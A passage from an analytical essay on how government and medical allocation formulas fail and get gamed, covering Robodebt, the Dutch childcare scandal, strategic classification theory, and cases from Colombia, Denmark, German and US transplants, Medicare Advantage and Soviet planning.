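Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law on benefits, had warned in late 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. A briefing in early 2015 told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said no change would be needed.

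A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined how this happened and reported in July 2023. It found that the secretary of the Department of Human Services knew the proposal was misleading but kept silent. According to the Commission, she knew that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the scheme could not produce the promised savings without averaging. She had told the Commission that the omission was an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

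The warnings continued after the launch. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the case never reached a court whose ruling would have bound the department in other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly after its Solicitor-General advised against it.

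By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Commission calculated that the scheme had cost over half a billion dollars more than it saved.

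Under the definition used earlier, averaging was an error rather than an act of discretion, because the law did not allow it. Managers did have lawful ways to respond to the warnings. They could have asked for new legislation, obtained final legal advice or appealed the tribunal's ruling to a higher court, but each of these would have put the expected savings at risk.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

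The Dutch government pays working parents an allowance that covers most of their childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. For years the tax authority recovered a whole year's allowance from parents who had not paid their full share or could not document that they had.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance is €10,000, and a mother pays only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. She has covered €11,500 of the cost, or about 96%. Under a proportionate rule, she would keep about 96% of the allowance and repay about €417. In such cases, the tax authority asked for the full €10,000 back.

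The Dutch tax authority chose parents to investigate in two main ways. From 2013, a statistical model scored applications for the risk of mistakes, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones without seeing the reasons for the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully taken into account whether applicants were Dutch citizens. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. In one case in 2014, the tax authority stopped the allowances of more than 200 families before establishing that any particular family had done wrong.

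Politicians had demanded tougher action after news broke in 2013 that criminal gangs were using Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits. The business case for the extra fraud staff required them to bring in enough money to cover their own cost. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, describes this expectation alongside pressure from ministers and parliament. Such a team has a reason to prefer full recovery to a €417 correction, and to avoid finding that a large investigation was a mistake.

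In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned senior officials in a memo that the authority had treated the 2014 group wrongly and ought to compensate them. They did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority's handling of the same case that August.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the state had recognised around 40,000 parents as victims, many of whom had lost savings, jobs or homes. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of affected families into care, but this count does not show how many were removed because of the debts.

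The savings target explains less in the Netherlands than in Australia. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years, until it reversed its position in October 2019. Officials who accepted the court's view could have demanded the full €10,000 even if their team had no savings target. *Blind to People and the Law*, the February 2024 report of a second parliamentary inquiry, blamed the government, parliament and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

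### Grading the cases

Below, "shown" means there is direct evidence that an incentive influenced a decision. "Plausible" means the incentive fits the decision, but nobody has ruled out other explanations. "Other causes sufficient" means the same thing would probably have happened without the incentive.

| Conduct | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR: delays and missing letters | Other causes sufficient | Delay earns no fee, and the launch was rushed |
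| WISeR: refusals | Incentive plausible | Refusals earn money, but nobody has compared reviewers on different pay |
| Robodebt: ignoring the legal warnings | Incentive shown | The Commission's finding on why the secretary kept silent |
| Netherlands: group investigations | Incentive plausible | The staff had to cover their cost, but ministers also demanded toughness |
| Netherlands: recovering whole allowances | Other causes sufficient | The highest administrative court accepted the rule until 2019 |

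The case with the strongest grade involved no contractor's fee. It may have earned that grade partly because it was investigated more closely, since the Royal Commission could compel officials to testify and hand over documents. EFF has had to sue for WISeR's records, which are mainly contracts, status reports and official letters. The "munchable" script also gets only a "plausible" grade, because although its corrections all lengthened the list of contracts to cancel, nobody has produced a message explaining why.

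## When a rule invites gaming

According to premise 4, people respond to what a system measures, so a formula can start to pick the wrong people even if its implementers had no bad motive.

### What counts as gaming

Changing an input without changing what it is meant to measure counts as gaming only if the aim is to win an undeserved result. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that learns that children with many books at home do better in class. If the school starts admitting pupils by counting books, parents can game the rule by filling an attic with books that nobody reads. Parents who buy books and read them with their child, however, may improve the child's prospects. A parent who miscounts the shelves makes an honest error, and one who points out a bookcase that the school missed corrects the record. All four can raise the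 count by the same amount, so the school cannot tell them apart from the number alone.

Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that break no rules. In *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) use "falsification" for any costly and socially wasteful effort to alter a score, from forgery to teaching to the test. Both legal and illegal methods can put the wrong person at the top of a list.

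Studying only for the test is partly gaming. Suppose a pupil memorises answers to likely questions and gains ten marks, but would have gained only four on a test of the whole syllabus. The other six marks come from gaming. If the test covers everything that matters, all ten marks are improvement. The model of manipulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) likewise excludes exams that lead students to learn.

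A family that gives a school a false address is plainly gaming the admission rule. Whether a family that actually moves nearby is gaming it too depends on why the school favours neighbours. If the aim is to shorten children's journeys, the move serves it. If living nearby is a proxy for growing up in a poor district, a rich family that rents a flat there for a year qualifies but defeats the aim. Nobody can tell which case applies until someone states the aim.

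A doctor who overstates a patient's illness to move him up a waiting list has a good motive, but if the list ranks patients correctly, she is gaming it and taking treatment from someone who needs it more. If the formula leaves out something that makes her patient worse off, he may deserve the higher place, as Colorado's claimants did when caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the software's errors. But the doctor sees only her own patients, so she can't easily judge whether his case is more urgent than the others on the list.

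### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Around the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

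Goodhart's law describes how the school's count of books stops predicting success. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity itself, as when Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects what the tests leave out.

Neither law gives the size of the effect, which depends on how difficult or expensive it is for people to change the input and how much this varies between them. If all applicants can add the same number of points, they stay in the same order and the designer can raise the pass mark.

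### A pass mark and two groups

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem, which they call strategic classification, as a game with two moves. First, a designer publishes a rule for accepting people. Each person then sees the rule and changes his inputs if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort the change takes. The designer wants to classify people correctly by their original inputs, so she has to anticipate these changes when she chooses the rule.

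For one natural class of gaming costs, which includes a fixed price per point, a fast method can get as close to the best possible accuracy as the designer likes. In the simplest case, the designer raises the pass mark by the number of points that people are willing to buy. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve.

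Suppose a test has a pass mark of 70, and passing is worth 20 to everyone. Members of group A pay 1 for each point they fake, while members of group B pay 4, perhaps because they cannot afford the same coaching. If people fake points even when they would only break even, A's members can add up to 20 points and B's up to 5. Each group has 60 applicants, one at every whole true score from 40 to 99, so 30 in each group deserve to pass.

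| Pass mark | Unqualified A who pass | Unqualified B who pass | Qualified B who fail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 75 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

A mark of 90 excludes every unqualified applicant from group A, but it also excludes qualified applicants from group B with true scores of 70 to 84. Every mark from 75 to 90 produces 15 mistakes, so a designer who only has to minimise mistakes can choose any mark in that range. Her choice changes the error profile, which is how the mistakes divide between wrongful grants and wrongful refusals, and between groups.

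It also changes the cost to qualified people. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost to a qualified person of being accepted. At a mark of 75, the burden is 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B. At 90, it is 7 for A and 28 for B, which is more than passing is worth. The paper proves that, for a broad class of costs, any gain in accuracy increases this burden. But the burden can also rise without a gain in accuracy, as it does in the example, where moving the mark from 75 to 90 multiplies it by 14.

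### What the remedies cost

A designer can drop the inputs that are easy to fake, but this throws away information. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) object in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that this approach treats every input as either impossible to fake or worthless, when people can fake most inputs with enough effort or money. Frankel and Kartik suggest in *Improving Information* that the designer commit to putting less weight on easily faked inputs than would otherwise seem best. This commitment is hard to keep because people game less when the weight is lower, which makes the data more reliable and tempts the designer to raise the weight again.

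Many firms keep the rule secret and refit it as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting with three behaviours, one of them very easy to fake. After a thousand rounds, the refitted rule was still alternating between a high and a low weight on that behaviour. They chose the numbers to show how badly refitting can go, and in other cases the rule stabilises.

Verification deals with false claims directly, but it is expensive. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) shows that a school admissions system needs to check a claim only if it could change whether the applicant gets in. Suppose 30 applicants say they have a sibling at the school. If, regardless of which other claims are true, 12 would get in without the claim and 10 would miss out even if it were true, staff need to check only the remaining eight. False claims among the other 22 may go unnoticed,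 but they don't change who gets a place.

An agency can also check winners at random and take the good away from anyone who lied. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) gives the condition for honesty to pay:

chance of winning honestly ≥ chance of winning with a lie − chance of an inspection after that lie.

If an honest applicant has a 10% chance and a liar would be certain to win, the agency must inspect at least 90% of such winners to remove the advantage of lying. Fines reduce the number of inspections needed. With a benefit worth 20 and a fine of 100, a liar who faces an inspection with probability *q* expects 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, while an honest applicant expects 2. Lying has no advantage once *q* reaches 15%. But an inspector may be unable to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and then people who make mistakes also face the heavy fine.

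*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design Without Distributional Information* describes a scheme that needs fewer audits when the same people compete repeatedly. The number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A housing agency could not reduce its audits much this way, because few households apply for a home hundreds of times.

Coarser rules make small lies less useful. If all scores from 60 to 69 count the same, nobody gains by moving from 62 to 65, but somebody on 69 still has as much reason to gain one more point. A lottery can make that boundary less sharp. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) finds that when applicants compete for limited grants, the best rule allocates partly at random near the cut-off. Some less deserving applicants then win by luck. Björkegren and colleagues also object that randomising undermines a main purpose of transparency,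 which is to let people know how they will be evaluated.

### Rules under which faking never pays

Perez-Richet and Skreta study lotteries designed so that nobody gains by faking. Let *α*(*s*) be the chance of a prize at score *s*, and let *c*(*t*|*s*) be the cost of showing a score of *t* when one's true score is *s*, as a fraction of the prize's value. A rule is falsification-proof if, for every pair of scores,

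*α*(*t*) − *α*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*t*|*s*).

In the pass mark example, a fake point costs a member of group A one-twentieth of the prize, so nobody in the group gains by faking if the chance of passing rises by at most 5 percentage points per point. The designer could set the chance at zero for a score of 60, 50% for 70 and 100% for 80. Somebody in group A with a true score of 65 then has a 25% chance. Faking 15 points would cost her 75% of the prize and raise her chance by 75 percentage points, so she would gain nothing. If the chance rose slightly more slowly with the score, she would lose by faking. A fake point costs members of group B four times as much, so they have even less reason to fake.

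On average, this lottery makes 10 mistakes across the two groups, compared with 15 for the best fixed marks, and nobody spends anything on faking. If group A is the only group, however, the lottery makes five mistakes and a fixed mark of 90 makes none, because every qualified applicant with a true score below 90 fakes the difference.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this happens more generally when faking has economies of scale, as with software that falsifies emissions readings, which costs little to extend once installed. The rule that selects the best recipients then depends on some deserving applicants paying to inflate their scores. Under the best falsification-proof rule, prizes go to slightly less deserving people on average, but no applicant is worse off and many are better off. That rule is typically S-shaped, with the chance of a prize rising fastest around the score at which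 an applicant becomes worth rewarding.

In two of the illustrations, honesty reduced the value of the allocation to the planner by 6.25% and 4.4% and raised applicants' total welfare by 144% and 209%. These figures come from the most favourable points on curves with invented costs, so they show only that such results are possible.

Their main result identifies when a planner should choose honesty even though no rule requires it. The planner gives weight *ζ* to applicants' welfare and weight *ξ* to the harm that faking does to others, such as lost trust. Let *w*(*s*) be the expected worth of giving a prize to somebody with true score *s*, and *ŵ* the value of keeping it. Define a lower score *L* and a higher score *H* by

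*w*(*L*) = *ŵ* − *ζ* and *w*(*H*) = *ŵ* + *ξ*.

When faking has constant or increasing returns to scale, and subject to a technical condition on faking downwards, honesty is optimal if

*c*(*H*|*L*) ≥ 1.

The condition is that faking a rise in score from *L* to *H* must cost at least as much as the prize is worth. If *L* is 62 and *H* is 82, the cost to a member of group A is exactly 20, which equals the worth of the prize, so the condition just holds. More concern for applicants lowers *L*, and more concern about harm to others raises *H*, so either makes the condition easier to meet. It is also easier to meet when the score is a weak guide to who deserves the prize, because the worth then changes slowly with the score, which moves *L* and *H* further apart.

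The designer needs to know how hard it is to fake a score, and a single rule has to raise the chance of passing gradually enough to deter the people who can fake most easily. If group B were the only group, the lottery could cover scores from 67.5 to 72.5, and an applicant with a true score of 75 would be certain to pass. With group A included, her chance falls to 75%, even though she has never considered faking.

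### The Kenyan phone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues measured those costs in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones.

In some weeks the app offered no reward for changing behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others, it paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by *x* actions costs a person ½*cx*² cents, and used the responses to estimate *c* for each behaviour. By their estimates, sending ten extra texts costs about 2 cents and making ten extra calls costs 24 cents. A person paid *b* cents per action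 does best to add *b*/*c* actions, so a reward of half a cent per action should lead to about 14 extra texts but only one extra call.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary rule, fitted to normal behaviour, or to one that accounted for gaming. They also randomly chose who would see the formula. In the ordinary rule for income, outgoing texts lowered a person's score and incoming texts raised it. The other rule cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and ignored incoming texts.

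The table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics. It covers all the characteristics in the experiment.

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Allows for gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary formula raised the error by 23% compared with keeping it hidden, while showing them the formula that allowed for gaming raised it by 9.3% from that same baseline. For income alone, the difference between the two published formulas was too small to distinguish from chance.

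This is good evidence that designers can reduce the damage from gaming by planning for it, but the 9.3% may not hold for other systems. Phone use predicted people's characteristics only weakly, accounting for about 3% of the variation in income. The rewards were similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, and people would presumably try much harder to game a system that allocates homes or transplants.

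A designer who wants to copy the method also needs to estimate the costs of faking, and most agencies will not run a months-long experiment to do so. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether answers to hypothetical survey questions could replace the experiment. The survey gave about four-fifths of the predicted improvement in accuracy for the rule on income, but none for the rule on intelligence.

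### Who can afford to respond

An implementer may find it hard to identify which applicants can game a rule most easily. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds gaming twice as easy as somebody at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, and most of the variation came from traits the researchers did not observe.

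An implementer who chooses the inputs also decides which behaviour to reward and how hard it will be for different people to respond. If a formula gives points for each month of homelessness, a household just below the cut-off has a reason to turn down a temporary room. Points for diagnosed health conditions reward people for seeing a doctor, which is easier for a household with insurance than for an equally sick one without it. Getting a diagnosis makes the record more accurate, so it is not gaming, but the household that cannot afford one still loses its place.

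An analyst's incentives can favour a rule that is easy to game. In the Kenyan data from weeks without rewards, the ordinary rule had a typical error of $3.66, compared with $3.74 for the rule that allowed for gaming. An analyst whose manager judges models by their accuracy on past records would choose the ordinary rule, but that rule did 51 cents worse than the other once people could see the formula.

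## How much gaming has been found

Premise 4 requires that people game real allocation systems, and not only experimental ones, often enough to change who benefits.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began a census of poor households to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. An interviewer recorded a family's housing, utilities, education and income, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers.

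In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew until 2003.

Economists call a pile-up of scores just below a cutoff "bunching". Poverty varies smoothly, so about as many families should score 48 as 47. If 9% of a town's interviews produce scores of 45 to 47 and only 3% produce scores of 48 to 50, somebody has probably been moving families below the cutoff.

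Bunching can also have innocent causes, so Camacho and Conover checked for several. They worked out how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no jump in that number at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained anything by lying, also showed no jump. They also found that officials had not started interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods.

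The recorded scores usually matched what the formula would give, so most of the cheating was in the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had the same supervisor, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff, compared with half of respondents in the 1993 survey.

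Local politicians had a motive, since voters wanted the insurance. Before officials knew the formula, people widely believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many municipalities did extra interviews around elections. Later, the jump at 47 was larger in places where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only during the six months before a vote. This is good evidence that officials were involved, because families hiding possessions on their own would have no reason to do it more before elections.

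Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget, which could have paid for more help for poorer people. Some of the three million may have been in real need that the formula missed. In 2003 the government started a second census with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities.

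### Danish school places

Until 2012, regional committees followed vague instructions when choosing among applicants to Danish high schools that had too many. From 2012, they had to rank applicants by travel time from home. The school application system takes addresses from the national register, and Danes can change their official address online in minutes.

*Playing the System* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) compared areas where schools had too many applicants with the rest of the country, before and after the rule change. Normally, about 0.6% of applicants changed address in the five months before the 1 March deadline. The new rule roughly doubled that share in the high-demand areas and had no such effect elsewhere. Most of the extra moves came in the last month, and families had not simply brought forward moves they would have made anyway.

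The researchers also needed to know if these families had really moved. In 2018 Copenhagen began writing to parents whose child had registered at a new address without them, asking for proof such as a lease or a bill for moving costs. The extra moves almost disappeared. The check may have deterred a few honest families, but most people who have really moved can prove it.

Richer families were more likely to respond. Address changes rose by more than 160% among applicants from the upper half of the local income distribution. The researchers estimate that more than one student in ten at some schools had changed address because of the rule.

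They also simulated admissions without the false addresses, and more than a quarter of the applicants who had missed their first choice were offered a place there. The simulation suggests that the applicants who lost places came from lower-income families and ended up with classmates whose average grades were 0.2 standard deviations lower.

### Livers and hearts

Since 2006 Germany has allocated livers by MELD score, which uses three blood values to predict a patient's risk of death within three months. One of the three is creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail but is artificially lowered by dialysis. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains that the rules therefore count a patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week as having a creatinine level of 4.0 mg/dl.

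In the standard formula, creatinine contributes 9.57 × ln(creatinine) points. A false report of dialysis therefore gives a patient with a normal level of 1.0

9.57 × ln 4 ≈ 13 extra points.

A patient with a true score of 15 would then appear to have 28. Ritschl's *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality* reports that 28 was the median score at transplant in 2015.

In 2012 it emerged that doctors at several German hospitals had falsified patients' data, in some cases by reporting dialysis that never happened. Inspectors compared the hospitals' reports with the patients' files. Nobody can say exactly which patients were harmed, because each false score moved many others down the list, and some of them would have died or recovered anyway. Parliament made such falsification a crime in 2013, and hospitals now need several specialists to agree before listing a patient.

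The scandal may have done more harm by discouraging donors. Ritschl reports that Germany had around 14 organ donors per million people each year from 2006 to 2011, but 10.4 in 2015. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the drop could have had other causes.

American heart doctors changed how they treated patients after a new allocation rule, without anyone having to falsify a record. Until October 2018, the United States sorted patients waiting for a heart into three broad tiers, and most were in the top one, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*. The new rule created six tiers and put more weight on the kind of machine supporting the patient. A patient with a balloon pump in the aorta could reach the second tier if tests showed the heart was failing badly enough.

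*Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps to support patients until a transplant then rose by more than 300%. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* finds that the share of transplant patients on ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, rose from 1.4% to 5.8%. Patients with some rarer heart diseases typically joined the list in the fourth tier and received a heart in the second. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* suggests that they moved up because they were put on balloon pumps.

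These figures probably overstate how much doctors changed their behaviour. A rule that favours patients on pumps will raise the share of transplant patients who have one, even if doctors treat everyone as before. A doctor may also choose a pump because the patient needs it. Choosing one mainly to move a patient up the list is gaming, and it exposes the patient to the risks of the procedure, but national totals cannot separate these motives. In 2023 the transplant network approved stricter rules, under which doctors must generally show that drugs have failed before a balloon pump qualifies a patient for the second tier.

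Doctors can also request an exception if they think a patient is sicker than the criteria suggest. The 2018 rule was meant to make exceptions rarer, but they rose to 30–40% of listings. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* reports that regional boards approve more than 95% of requests, and that patients with exceptions are less likely to die while waiting. Boards review requests retrospectively, so a patient may receive a heart before the review.

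*Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* gives reasons to doubt that this is widespread gaming. In the top two tiers, patients with exceptions died less often than others in their tier but much more often than patients in the tiers below. In the third and fourth tiers, they died more often than the patients who met the standard criteria. The study concludes that doctors and boards had put these patients in roughly the right tiers.

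### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed sum for each member, which rises with the number and seriousness of the member's recorded illnesses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example. In 2022 an insurer would have received $8,010 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease.

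MedPAC measures the effect by comparing members' risk scores with those of people in traditional Medicare who have the same age, sex and eligibility for Medicaid, and who are alike in whether they live in an institution. It projects that the insurers' scores will be about 10% higher in 2026. The law requires CMS to cut all the insurers' scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut them by more. That leaves them at

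1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.035,

or about 4% too high, which will cost Medicare $22 billion in 2026. MedPAC puts the total extra cost of Medicare Advantage at $76 billion, but most of that arises because the insurers attract people who cost less than their scores predict.

Not all of the $22 billion comes from gaming. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to record every illness. Part of the gap may exist because insurers keep more complete records. MedPAC says it often cannot separate the causes with the available data.

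Other evidence suggests that more complete records do not fully explain the insurers' higher diagnosis rates. MedPAC cites a study that used laboratory tests and medical records and found obesity and chronic kidney disease no more common among the insurers' members, yet the insurers reported obesity 96% more often in the 2021 payment data. In 2022 they submitted 9 million diagnoses that came only from "chart reviews", in which staff or software search a patient's file for conditions that the doctor's bill left out. No other record showed that a doctor or hospital had treated those conditions that year.

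Taxpayers bear most of the cost, and Medicare members pay some of it through higher premiums. Insurers that record fewer diagnoses also lose money, because the 5.9% cut to risk scores applies to all insurers. In 2024, insurers with 16% of members had risk scores too low to make up for the cut, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. The cut is similar to the higher pass mark in strategic classification.

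CMS had more success with a new formula, phased in between 2024 and 2026, that drops or limits the diagnoses insurers report unusually often. On the 2024 data, the gap with traditional Medicare is about 9% under the new formula and 18% under the old one. CMS's *CY 2027 Rate Announcement* also excludes chart-review diagnoses that are not linked to a visit, except for people who change insurers. According to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), these unlinked diagnoses were only a third of those that chart reviews added in 2022. Insurers may also respond by linking more diagnoses to visits.

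### Soviet output targets

Soviet factory managers often lacked the personal interest in correct information that Kantorovich thought planning needed. Planners frequently set targets by weight or volume, which can reward making the wrong product. For example, a mill that must produce 100 tonnes of steel sheet can meet the target with fewer, thicker sheets, even if its customers need thin ones.

According to lecture notes by Grigoriadis, managers who missed the target got no bonus, and those who beat it got only a little more than those who just met it. The notes cite 1952 work by the economist Joseph Berliner on managers who knew that planners would use whatever they learned about a factory's capacity. Planners based next year's target partly on this year's output. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calls this practice almost universal in economic planning.

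Suppose a manager earns 100 roubles for each unit above the target, and planners raise the next target by half of any excess. If he produces one extra unit this year, he earns 100 roubles. Next year's target is then half a unit higher, which costs him 50 roubles if his output returns to normal. The year after, the target is still a quarter of a unit higher, which costs him 25, and so on. These losses eventually add up to the 100 roubles he earned.

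A manager who cares less about the future still gains something. Let *b* be the bonus per unit, *λ* the share of the excess that planners add to the target, and *r* the rate at which he discounts later years. His net gain from the extra unit is

*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*).

With *b* = 100, *λ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, this comes to about 17 roubles. If the extra unit is more trouble to him than that, he hides the capacity. Planners who treat past output as a measure of capacity then set the target too low.

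The main studies are theoretical, so it is unclear how much output the country lost. In *The Ratchet*, Keren, Miller and Thornton find that a manager who wants the largest bonuses over time would typically, but not always, produce below capacity. In *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, Bain, Miller and colleagues question the conventional view that managers hide capacity.

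A Soviet reform tied the bonus to the target itself, as Weitzman, in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, describes. With invented rates, suppose a manager earns 2 roubles for each unit he promises and 1 for each unit above the promise, and loses 3 for each unit he falls short. If he can make 110 units, he earns

- 210 roubles if he promises 100;
- 220 roubles if he promises 110;
- 210 roubles if he promises 120.

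The manager does best to tell the truth, at least for one year. But Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners typically revise incentive schemes in light of past results. If an honest promise this year leads to harsher terms next year, the manager again has a reason to hide what he can do.

### Who does the gaming

| Case | What people changed | Who changed it | How researchers or inspectors found it | Size |
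|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Answers in a poverty census | Mainly local officials | Bunching; identical answers | About 3 million people |
| Denmark | Home addresses | Applicants and their families | Comparing areas before and after a new rule | An extra 0.6% of applicants in high-demand areas |
| German livers | Reported medical data | Doctors | Checking patients' files | Unclear |
| US hearts | Treatments and exception requests | Doctors | Comparing years before and after a new rule | Pump use up more than 300%, partly for other reasons |
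| Medicare Advantage | Recorded diagnoses | Insurers and doctors working with them | Comparing similar people in traditional Medicare | $22 billion in 2026, including honest coding |
| Soviet factories | Output | Managers | Economic models and Berliner's research | Unknown |

In five of the six cases, the people who changed the input were intermediaries, not applicants. Intermediaries deal with many applicants, so they learn how the rule works and can reuse that knowledge. Some also sell their help or give it as a favour. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) reports that an official in Huaihua, China, arranged primary school places for more than 200 ineligible children between 2017 and 2020.

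Applicants sometimes game a rule themselves, as the Danish families did, and they need not be rich to do so. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households in the country of Georgia manipulated their own welfare scores, which also bunched at a cut-off for benefits.

Detection methods may make intermediaries look more dominant than they are. An official who copies one set of answers 45,000 times leaves obvious evidence, but if thousands of families each hide a refrigerator without knowing the cut-off, their scores all fall a little and no spike appears. Camacho and Conover mention stories of Colombians who hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview, but bunching could not show how common this was.

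Some studies found little gaming where it wasn't worthwhile or people didn't know how. Even in the high-demand parts of Denmark, almost 99% of applicants kept their address. Colombia's scores showed no clear jump at 47 before officials learned the formula, and two of the ten largest Medicare Advantage insurers gained nothing from their coding after the 5.9% cut. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some systems, so a designer has to ask who can change each input and what they would gain.

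The evidence offers only limited support for the claim that agencies must hide their formulas from applicants. The gaming in Colombia began when the government gave the formula to officials. Hiding a formula from patients would not have stopped the German doctors or the American insurers, who needed to know the rules to do their work.

The Danish case is better evidence for secrecy, since families could not easily game rules that were too vague to predict. But headmasters had complained that the vague rules led to unfair battles between schools, and Copenhagen later stopped most of the gaming by asking for proof of address while keeping the ranking rule public.

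Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals gaming Colombia's second census even though its formula was secret. A family can guess that it should look poorer without knowing the formula. Secrecy makes such gaming harder to detect, because people who don't know the cutoff can't bunch just below it.

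## Whether code hides choices, and whether secrecy is justified

Keeping a formula secret makes it harder for applicants to game, but also harder for voters and councillors to examine. Premise 5 is that the public cannot easily see implementers' choices even when nobody is trying to hide them. Some scholars believe instead that software makes such choices easier to see.

### What a formula has to state

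A caseworker who gives a home to one family and not another may never have to say how she weighed illness against months of homelessness. If a formula gives one point per month and five per health condition, anyone who has it can see that one condition counts as much as five months, and can dispute that rate. They can also rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex, to see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a caseworker's judgement.

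Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) apply this argument to discrimination. They argue that human decisions are often too ambiguous for a court to tell whether anyone discriminated, while algorithms are specific enough to make trade-offs between competing values visible. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, likewise suggest that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that used to be obscure.

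The American detention tool supports them. Koulish and Evans could count the changes to its scoring, and Hausman could measure the effect of a later change because it had a date. They could not have done this with gradual shifts in officers' opinions.

But Koulish and Evans needed freedom of information requests to get the scoring rules. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on appropriate requirements. Three of the four later co-wrote *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), which models a designer whose private objective can differ from the policymaker's. Such a designer has a reason to keep the formula private.

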